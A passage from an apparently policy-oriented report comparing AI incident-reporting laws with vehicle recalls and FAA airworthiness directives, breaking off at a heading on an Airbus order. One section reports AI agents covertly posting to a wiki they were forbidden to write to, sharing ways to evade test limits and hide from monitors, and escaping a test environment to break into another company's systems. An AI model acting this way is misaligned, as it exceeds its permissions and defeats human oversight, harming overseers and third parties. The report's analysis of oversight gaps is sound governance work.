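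| EU code of practice: providers of those models that sign it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | Authority in the country where it happened |
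| California's SB 53: developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027: developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A state office for frontier AI |

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The definition also requires that the AI system "directly or indirectly"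 led to the harm. The FDA's rule is easier to apply because the company doesn't have to judge the cause first.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents with general-purpose models come from the code of practice, which providers may choose to sign. Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a number of days. Under the code, the deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories must also track and document incidents throughout a model's life and take corrective action. The Commission accepts the code as a way of showing compliance with the Act.

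Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software developers, stresses that a company may send an incomplete first report and finish it later, but must not alter evidence. A deployer that finds a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as medical devices, companies use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, so the article may not affect many companies yet.

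California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, but these count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California also lets the public report incidents.

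### The agents on the German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI was running a large group of agents on evaluation tasks. The agents could read DseWiki, an old and largely inactive German-language site about programming, but were not supposed to write to it. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton) reports that they found a way to post through a web request. For about two months they used the site as a message board, sharing answers and tips on how to get around the limits of their test environment and hide from human monitors. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, later discovered the activity. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports over 15,000 edits, while Benton reports more than 18,000 posts. When the wiki's moderators began to delete pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page.

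Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when the company found out. The researchers saw the activity stop abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and concluded that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company confirmed the incident the next day but did not say when it had learned of it.

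It's also unclear whether OpenAI reported the incident to the EU. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took the report to be about the wiki and noted that he would not say when OpenAI had sent it. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported a different incident, an attack on the company Hugging Face, and had not reported the wiki incident. Euractiv's account is later and clearly separates the two incidents, so it may be more reliable.

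The Hugging Face attack was much easier to classify than the wiki incident. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly and told the AI Office, but it treated the wiki incident as "misalignment", meaning that a model pursued something its developers did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code of practice has no clear category for misalignment that causes no measurable harm.

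Nobody died in the wiki incident, and no critical infrastructure failed. The moderators had to clean up thousands of posts, but that is hardly serious harm to property. The five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach comes closest to applying, because the agents had found a way round a restriction. But DseWiki lets the public edit its pages, and the agents stole nothing. Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether the wiki agents ran on a released model. It said the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that it had never released.

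California's fourth category seems to fit better, since the agents were sharing ways to hide from monitors. But a developer would have to report this behaviour only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and could easily decide that posts on an old wiki did not. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that American transparency laws would not cover these events. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the AI Act covered the Hugging Face attack but may not cover later incidents.

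Drug regulators have little experience with this kind of event, because a drug does its harm in a patient's body. Aviation is a closer match, because pilots report when two aircraft pass too close to each other even if both land safely, since the same mistake could kill people next time. The wiki event was also a near miss, so the many AI reporting duties that require actual harm would not cover it.

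In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published OpenAI framework for serious incidents. On 16 September 2026, after the wiki became public, OpenAI announced one and disclosed further cases of misalignment. By then, outside researchers had also reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library, in May. Euractiv confirmed that OpenAI had sent the AI Office no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

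The reporting duties also have a geographical gap. If an American company's agent broke into a health database run by the Japanese government, none of the duties in the table would require the company to warn Japan. A European deadline would be of little use to Japan, because the reports go to the AI Office and to authorities within the EU.

### How often companies find their own failures

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that companies monitor their AI systems. They started with 1,365 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and pure misinformation. They then searched the reports by computer for evidence of nine duties in the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and an American voluntary standard.

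Companies' internal monitoring found only 24 of the 480 failures. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 456 (95%). In 77.1% of cases, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Among the cases serious enough for the Act's reporting duty, it found no sign of a report in 82.9%. Companies or authorities recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but mostly after the harm had occurred.

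These figures suggest that when an AI failure becomes public, an outsider has usually found it. They don't mean that companies miss 95% of failures. If a company spots a fault and fixes it the next day, the case will probably never reach a public database. Many of the incidents also happened before the EU rules applied, or outside Europe, so not reporting them was often legal.

Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the internally detected cases complied at least partly with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. They suggest that companies should therefore put monitoring first. This may be good advice, but the comparison is partly circular because the researchers used how a failure was discovered as one of their signs of monitoring.

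AI medical devices provide better evidence because their makers already work under full product regulation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had allowed to be sold. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance, and the most common reason was a faulty diagnosis or measurement.

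The early recalls suggest that checks before sale missed problems that ordinary use soon revealed. The other 890 devices may have had faults that hospitals didn't notice or report. The recalls also show that post-market surveillance can work for AI when the product and its maker are easy to identify and the product has a narrow purpose. If software for reading chest scans misses a tumour, a radiologist can check the scan and report the error to the maker. General-purpose models have no single correct output to check against, and many of their users couldn't recognise a wrong answer.

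### When the provider holds the evidence

A provider of a hosted model can search its own records without waiting for anyone to complain. Every request passes through its servers or those of its cloud partners, so it could look for all the sessions in which an agent deleted backups, including deletions the owners haven't noticed. The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance claims in a similar way, but those claims show whether a patient was hospitalized. A chatbot's log contains the exact advice, but the provider usually can't tell whether anybody followed it.

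Companies also keep logs for only a limited time. Ansari reports that when customers use certain powerful models on Google's Vertex AI cloud service, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable, Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days, regardless of the model provider's own policy. That is long enough to investigate a sudden attack but would be too short for a slow harm like rofecoxib's.

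Longer storage would make the privacy problem worse. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a government with open access to those conversations would have a powerful tool for spying on them. One compromise would be to follow Sentinel, in which insurers can run the FDA's analysis on their own records and send back totals. An AI regulator could ask every provider to run the same search and return only the number of cases and sessions. The regulator would have to rely on providers to search honestly, unless an independent auditor could check the results.

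Deliberate misuse is harder to detect than a drug's side effect because whoever is responsible may try to hide it. A person who wants help with a weapon can split the request into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. The agents on the wiki were exchanging advice on how to avoid monitors. Nolan reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer model Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than the previous model's did. A lack of harm reports should therefore reassure a regulator less about an AI model than about a drug.

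The provider also decides what outsiders may see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to examine the incident on terms it set. According to Nolan, the investigators had a few days at OpenAI's offices and could study only roughly the week of the attack, which left out a separate, longer break-in to OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company for future access and have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

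Merck had a similar advantage with Vioxx, since it ran the trials and held the data. But doctors could examine their own patients, and researchers could study health-plan records that Merck did not control. Few outsiders have comparable records of what a hosted model has done, except when it leaves traces on somebody else's website. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to get access to models and evaluate them itself instead of relying on companies' reports. According to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control.

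## How vehicle recalls turn a defect finding into a free repair

Regulators mostly respond to a drug's problems by changing its label, because the company can rarely repair the drug, but a carmaker can replace a faulty part, and American law requires it to do so for free. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, does not approve vehicles before companies build them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). It sets minimum standards and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them, so the law relies heavily on recalls. In 2024 the agency processed 1,073 recalls covering over 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026).

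### From complaints to an investigation

Suppose a carmaker has sold a million cars whose steering occasionally locks. Drivers can complain to NHTSA, but the manufacturer learns much more because its dealers do the warranty repairs and its lawyers receive the claims. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 to get more of this information to the agency, after Firestone tyres came apart on Ford Explorers. Ford had replaced the tyres in other countries before NHTSA knew of the problem.

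NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations* describes the data that manufacturers now send every quarter. They report how many vehicles they have made, which makes it possible to calculate the rate of problems per vehicle. Drug reports don't allow this because they don't include how many people took the drug. Manufacturers also report any incidents involving death or injury, and totals for property damage claims, complaints, warranty claims and field reports, in which staff or dealers describe a fault. If a company decides on a safety recall abroad, it has five days to tell NHTSA.

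NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation screens reports of possible defects for patterns, and anyone can petition the agency to investigate. If the office finds a pattern, it usually opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for crash reports, complaints and its view of the problem. The office can then close the case or move to an engineering analysis, in which it may test parts, inspect crashed cars and compare the failure rate with that of similar models. If the evidence still points to a defect, the agency asks the company to recall the cars.

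### What counts as a defect

The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023) defines a defect almost circularly, saying that it "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". It defines safety more usefully, as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury if one happens. Steering that locks in one car in 10,000 may therefore well be a safety defect, even though a radio that fails in every car is not.

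In 1975 a federal appeals court considered wheels that broke on General Motors pickup trucks, often after owners had overloaded the trucks with camper bodies. It held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, which includes misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. How many failures are significant depends on how severe they are. The government did not have to identify the engineering fault that caused the failures.

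These rules would suit AI models fairly well, because engineers often can't explain why a model misbehaves and a provider can foresee plenty of misuse. But "normal operation" would be harder to define for a model than for a wheel, because people use the same model for tax returns, poetry and running a company's servers.

### Why nearly every recall is "voluntary"

Under section 30118 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a recall usually starts when the manufacturer learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it affects safety. People call this a voluntary recall because no official ordered it, but once the manufacturer has made that decision, it must notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a remedy.

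The company has five working days to report. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), Part 573 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the report to identify the affected cars, explain why similar ones are not included, and estimate what percentage of the affected cars actually have the defect. The report must also describe the danger and the planned remedy. It must give a chronology of the events that led to the decision, including warranty claims and when the company received them, so readers can see how long the company took.

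NHTSA can also decide for itself that a vehicle has a defect. It issues an initial decision with its evidence, publishes a notice, and lets the manufacturer and anyone else argue against the decision. If its final decision is that the defect exists, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the cars. The manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

Recalls can be very slow when a company refuses to carry them out. In 2023 NHTSA asked ARC Automotive, a parts maker, to recall 67 million airbag inflators because a few had exploded. ARC refused. That September, the agency issued an initial decision that about 52 million inflators were defective, but it had not made a final decision by the end of 2024.

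NHTSA rarely orders a recall, but its power to do so affects most other recalls. A company that refuses its request faces a public hearing, a published file of evidence and perhaps years of litigation, and may have to recall the cars anyway, so most companies agree to the request. NHTSA would have much less influence if it could only ask, especially when a repair costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

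A company's duties begin when it decides that a defect exists, so it may be tempted to keep investigating and never decide. A federal court ruled in 1983 that the duties also apply when a manufacturer should have recognised the defect. But NHTSA still has to find out what the company knew, usually years later.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors took more than ten years to decide that a bad ignition switch was a safety defect. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could knock it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags.

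GM engineers found the problem in 2001, while developing the Ion. Customers complained about the Cobalt soon after it went on sale in 2004. GM classed the stalling as an inconvenience, because a driver could still steer and brake with some effort, and in 2005 it told dealers to suggest lighter key rings. The people who decided this had not connected the switch to the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stiffer switch but kept the old part number, so the two switches looked identical in GM's records. For years, GM's investigators couldn't work out why airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones.

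GM began the recall in February 2014 and soon extended it to about 2.6 million cars. The replacement part cost about a dollar. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The company paid NHTSA a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect late and, in 2015, paid $900 million to settle a criminal case over hiding it from the agency.

NHTSA did badly too. Its staff considered a formal investigation into the airbags in 2007 and again in 2010, and both times decided there wasn't enough of a pattern to justify one.

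GM already had complaints, warranty claims and crash files, so more reports would probably not have helped much. It put them in the wrong category, and the category determined who looked at them and how urgently. AI providers could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI classed its agents' takeover of the German wiki as "misalignment", which has no clear place in the EU's reporting rules.

### The letter and the repair

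After a defect finding, the manufacturer must locate the vehicles' owners. The U.S. Code's *Notification procedures*, section 30119, requires it to use state registration records or other available sources. If those don't identify an owner, the manufacturer must write to the last buyer it knows of. The letter must describe the defect and the risk, offer a free remedy, give the earliest date for it, and explain how to complain to NHTSA if the dealer won't help.

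Under Part 577 of the federal rules, a company must send owners a letter within 60 days of reporting a defect to NHTSA, even if the fix isn't ready (NHTSA, *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*, 2025). In that case, the first letter warns owners about the defect, and a second follows when they can book the repair. If too few owners respond, NHTSA can order more letters.

Section 30120 of the U.S. Code lets the manufacturer repair the car, replace it with an equivalent one, or refund the price minus depreciation. Nearly all manufacturers choose repair. If the company fails to repair a car adequately within a reasonable time, normally 60 days after the owner brings it in, the company has to replace the car or refund the owner. If delay risks serious injury or death, NHTSA can require a company to speed up, for example by finding more parts suppliers. The right to a free remedy ends 15 years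 after the first sale.

Dealers may not hand over a new car with an unrepaired defect. Large rental companies must stop renting out affected cars within 24 hours of receiving the recall notice, or 48 hours if it covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. But used-car dealers may sell cars with unrepaired defects, and no federal law requires private owners to get the repair.

The manufacturer then reports its progress every quarter for two years and once a year for three more. It counts the cars it has repaired, those it inspected and found to be fine, and those it couldn't reach because they had been exported, stolen or scrapped, or because the recall letter never arrived. NHTSA publishes the completion rates every year.

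### Takata

In the Takata airbag recall, everyone accepted that the product was dangerous, but there weren't enough parts to fix it. The company's inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity. It then burns too fast in a crash, bursting the inflator's metal case and spraying fragments at people in the car.

Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008 because of faulty airbags. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, puts the eventual American total at 67 million airbags in cars from 19 manufacturers. The airbags had caused 27 deaths and over 400 injuries in the United States.

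No supplier could make tens of millions of inflators quickly. In 2015 NHTSA took charge of the repair schedule, the first time it had done so in any recall, and gave priority to the cars at greatest risk, based on age and exposure to heat and humidity. Some owners received a new inflator of the same basic type, which was safe for the time being but would need replacing later. Others learned by letter that their airbag might kill them and that no replacement was available.

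Five quarters into its Takata airbag recalls, Mercedes-Benz had repaired only 12.2% of the affected cars, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. GAO reports that manufacturers eventually completed almost 80% of Takata repairs, but only after years of monthly reminders, free loan cars and repairs at owners' homes.

### How many cars get repaired

NHTSA calculates the completion rate as follows:

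completion rate = cars repaired, or inspected and found to need no repair / (cars recalled − cars exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unreachable)

For recalls that major manufacturers began between 2018 and 2022, the average was 62.1% after five quarters, weighted by the number of cars. A broader average for vehicle recalls from 2012 to 2022 is 65.8%. About a third of recalled cars therefore remain unrepaired after more than a year, and the figures differ greatly between recalls:

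| Recalls | Average completion rate |
|---|---|
| Oldest car 0–3 years old (2018–2022) | 84.1% |
| Oldest car 4–9 years old (2018–2022) | 62.6% |
| Oldest car 10 or more years old (2018–2022) | 34.2% |
| Remedy available within 60 days (2010–2022) | About 67% |
| Remedy not available for a year (2010–2022) | About 45% |

A car's age has the largest effect on whether a recall repair gets done. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer knows who bought them. An old car may be on its third owner and go to a local garage, which has no duty to check for recalls. A late remedy also lowers the completion rate, perhaps because owners who have already tried to get the repair don't try again. This effect may be partly due to the Takata recalls, which involved both old cars and a shortage of parts. NHTSA's statistical model predicts completion rates from age, delay and manufacturer,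 but its predictions are within ten percentage points of the actual rate for only 61% of recalls. Much of the variation must come from things the agency doesn't measure, such as how frightened the owners are.

Many owners never get the recall letter. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices, and up to 30% of unrepaired cars in older recalls change owner or address each year. NHTSA describes several ways to get more cars repaired. Letters from state motor vehicle departments led to two to three times as many repairs as the manufacturer's letters alone. Emails through a toll-road operator in Virginia did eight to ten times better than other methods. Writing "kill" and "explode" instead of "defective" also helps, because many owners with Takata airbags thought the airbag might simply not inflate.

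Even an owner who understands the danger may not have time to take the car in. About 40% of owners in one survey gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a repair. Australia refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags and achieved a completion rate of 99.9%. NHTSA can't make American owners get recall repairs.

To see what the completion rate means for safety, take the 1,000,000 cars with bad steering and suppose that the defect injures one person a year for every 100,000 cars. Without a recall there would be ten injuries a year. At a completion rate of 70%, 300,000 cars remain unrepaired and there would be about three:

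remaining harm per year = cars recalled × (1 − completion rate) × yearly risk per car

The formula assumes that the repair works and that repaired and unrepaired cars were equally dangerous before the repair. The second assumption failed for Takata, since the oldest airbags were often the most dangerous and their owners the hardest to reach. Suppose half of the million cars are new, with one injury a year per 100,000 cars, and half are old, with three injuries a year per 100,000. Together they cause 20 injuries a year. If owners of 90% of the new cars and 50% of the old ones get the repair, the overall rate is still 70%. But the unrepaired cars cause eight injuries a year, so injuries fall by only 60%.

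The official repair rate can also be too high, because it excludes cars labelled unreachable. Some of these may still be in use, because states keep inconsistent records of scrapped cars. NHTSA cites one stakeholder's finding that as many as half of the vehicles in transit were wrongly labelled unreachable.

### Repairs by software

A carmaker can now correct some defects without a mechanic by sending new software to the car over a mobile or home network. This removes most of the reasons for low completion rates, since owners don't have to wait for parts or keep an appointment. NHTSA officials told GAO they were seeing more of these recalls over time.

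Tesla has made the most prominent use of software updates as recall remedies. In December 2023 it recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. The remedy was an update that added more warnings and checks. The following April, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, after at least 20 crashes in updated cars. The agency also noted that part of the update worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse some of it. Almost every car had received the update, but this high completion rate was weak evidence that drivers were any safer.

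Software also makes it easy to fix a defect quietly. In September 2021, while NHTSA was investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles, Tesla sent out an update to help Autopilot recognise flashing emergency lights but did not file a recall. NHTSA wrote to ask why, and pointed out that companies must report safety defects even when they fix them over the air.

A recall filing puts the defect, the number of cars and the chronology on public record, where crash victims, rival manufacturers and the agency can use them. That is useful even when the car is repaired without leaving the garage, though some drivers find it silly to call this a recall. Providers of hosted AI models often change their models without announcing what was wrong, so outsiders can't tell that a fault existed or whether a competitor's model might share it.

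### Waymo's driverless fleet

Waymo has even more control over its cars than Tesla does. It runs its own fleet of driverless taxis, so it can update or park every car without asking a private owner, and passengers can't refuse an update or switch it off.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It had finished updating the software months earlier, so the recall was essentially a public report of a repair already done.

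Waymo's next recall, in December 2025, covered 3,067 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had updated the fleet in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after Waymo said it had made improvements.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) after several had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction sites (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

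The problem came back that autumn, and on 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department cited three cars that had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another that had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

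Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record cites a report that Waymo had already sent an update for this. The other was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had happened 11 times, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. In late November, Waymo still had no final remedy for the freeway problem and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

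Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. It also calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Neither point rules out a defect, because the legal test is whether a particular fault poses an unreasonable risk. A car that drives among road workers clearly could. This test seems right, because a low overall crash rate doesn't remove the danger to those workers, and a company can correct one fault without giving up the software's other advantages. But if California had taken the cars off every road, some of their passengers would have travelled with more dangerous human drivers instead.

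This fleet is the closest to a hosted AI model of all the vehicles that NHTSA regulates. One company controls all the software, records what it does and can change it everywhere within days, without an address list or spare parts. The company can also withdraw one use, such as freeway driving, and keep the rest, as an AI provider might turn off a model's web access.

Part 573 covers vehicles and equipment that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". That describes a customer's car but fits Waymo's fleet awkwardly, though Waymo files recalls anyway. A hosted model never leaves the control of its provider or the provider's cloud partners, so a recall law for AI would need a different trigger, such as letting the public use the model.

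The hard part for such a fleet is finding a fix that works. If a kettle's base overheats, an engineer can test a new base on a bench. But a road closure may involve cones, a barrier, a sign, a parked truck or a worker waving a flag, in the dark or in rain. New software that handles the first 11 cases may fail on the twelfth. It may also cause new problems, such as making cars stop in fast traffic beside cones that a crew forgot to collect.

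Completion rates are almost useless here, because Waymo could update all 4,488 cars overnight and still have a dangerous fleet. The company and NHTSA would have to count failures instead. By the rule of three, the updated cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering one before anyone could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Engineers can run many of these tests more safely in simulation, but only for the kinds of closure they have thought to include.

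An AI provider faces the same problem with a much wider range of tasks. A model retrained to refuse a dangerous request may still comply when the user rewords it. Unlike Waymo's cars at construction sites, AI models also face people who deliberately look for ways around their safeguards, often within hours of an update.

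## How airworthiness directives bind everyone who operates a flawed design

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to everyone who operates a given type of aircraft. They may not fly it unless they carry out a stated inspection or repair, or keep to a stated limit. A car recall, by contrast, puts nearly all the duties on the maker, and an American driver can ignore a recall letter for years and legally keep driving.

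### The records behind a directive

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner, regulators have to approve its design, including the materials, software and operating limits. Every aircraft of that type must match the approved "type design", so a design flaw in one probably affects the others. A national register lists each aircraft's owner, and maintenance records list its parts and software versions. If the FAA orders airlines to replace a certain computer, they can check their maintenance records to find which aircraft have it.

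The manufacturer, as holder of the design approval, must report any failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has led to one of a list of dangerous events, such as a fire or a flight-control fault. ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, quotes this rule from section 21.3 of the federal aviation regulations. As ARSA words the deadline, the manufacturer has 24 hours to report after making that determination. It doesn't have to report problems that it attributes to improper maintenance or use. A manufacturer can therefore delay its report by being slow to decide, as a carmaker can, and may not have to report at all if it blames the pilots.

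According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the manufacturer must then design a correction and build it into new aircraft. Owners and operators are responsible for complying with the directive.

eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, a continuously updated online version of the rules, sets out a two-part legal test for issuing a directive. The FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in a product, and that it is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". The FAA can issue a directive for a whole type if a wing cracked because its metal was too thin, but if a fuel truck dented one aircraft's wing, it deals with that aircraft alone. An operator who doesn't comply with a directive breaks the law again on every flight.

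An airline that knows a better way to remove the danger can propose an "alternative method of compliance", but may use it only if the responsible FAA manager agrees that it is safe enough. A directive still applies to an aircraft that its owner has modified. If the modification interferes with the required repair, the owner must ask the FAA to approve an alternative, and either show that the modification removed the danger or propose another way to deal with it.

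A draft of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* tells staff not to skip issuing a directive just because the manufacturer says every aircraft already has the fix. Without a directive, the unsafe design would still be approved, and a mechanic could later reinstall the old part.

### Three speeds

The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. If waiting for comments would be dangerous, it can publish a binding rule immediately and take comments afterwards.

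If publication would take too long, the FAA sends an emergency directive straight to owners and operators. According to the draft manual, this binds only people who actually receive it, so the FAA publishes the same text soon afterwards to bind everyone else. The FAA needs the register to know where to send emergency directives.

An emergency directive often contains only a temporary measure. The FAA generally can't use one to impose a permanent redesign if there is time for the public to comment first. Its directives also bind only operators of US-registered aircraft, so other countries' regulators have to issue their own.

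### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The sensor was a refurbished part with an error of 21 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. MCAS relied on that sensor alone and kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed pilots did not need to know MCAS existed.

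The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual for stopping unwanted movements of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The instructions drew on procedures that crews already had, and the directive didn't name MCAS. The FAA called the directive "interim action".

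The process for issuing the directive worked. The FAA quickly recognised that other aircraft had the same flaw and sent the directive to every known US owner. But the directive left the faulty software in place and relied on pilots to cope with it.

About a month after the crash, the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed the design, there would be at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Roll Call, 2019). The agency also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

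A rough calculation suggests why the FAA may have thought it could wait for new software instead of grounding the aircraft. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the fleet would fly for 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would mean one every 9,600 aircraft-years. Only a few hundred of the aircraft were flying at the time, and they flew for about 100 aircraft-years over the next four months. At that rate, the chance of another crash in that period would have been about 1%.

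That figure depends heavily on the pilots:

expected crashes = number of times MCAS misfires × share of crews who fail to recover

If the forecast was based on 1 crew in 100 failing, but the true share was 1 in 2, the expected number of crashes was 50 times the forecast number. The chance of a crash within four months was then about 40%, rather than about 1%.

There was already some reason to doubt the 1 in 100 figure. Another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash and survived, so one of the first two crews had failed. Two flights are a tiny sample, and neither crew had seen the directive. But Boeing had better evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test.

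The committee also reports that in February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one off" and attributed it to poor performance by the pilots. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so.

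The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. A new directive, replacing the one from 2018, required each aircraft to have new flight-control and display software, a revised flight manual, changes to the stabiliser's wiring, a sensor test and a trial flight before it could return to service (FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*). Boeing had worked hard to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for the MAX, but now recommended it for all MAX pilots.

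The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the crashes followed its usual process for assessing risk, HSToday reports. This is more worrying than if staff had broken the rules. According to AVweb, the inspector general also found that the guidance for that process had not changed in more than a decade, and that the FAA lacked measurable data on how people behave in such situations. The FAA could legally have grounded the planes in November 2018, but it thought a change to the manual was sufficient because it relied on an untested assumption about pilots.

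### The Airbus A320 software order

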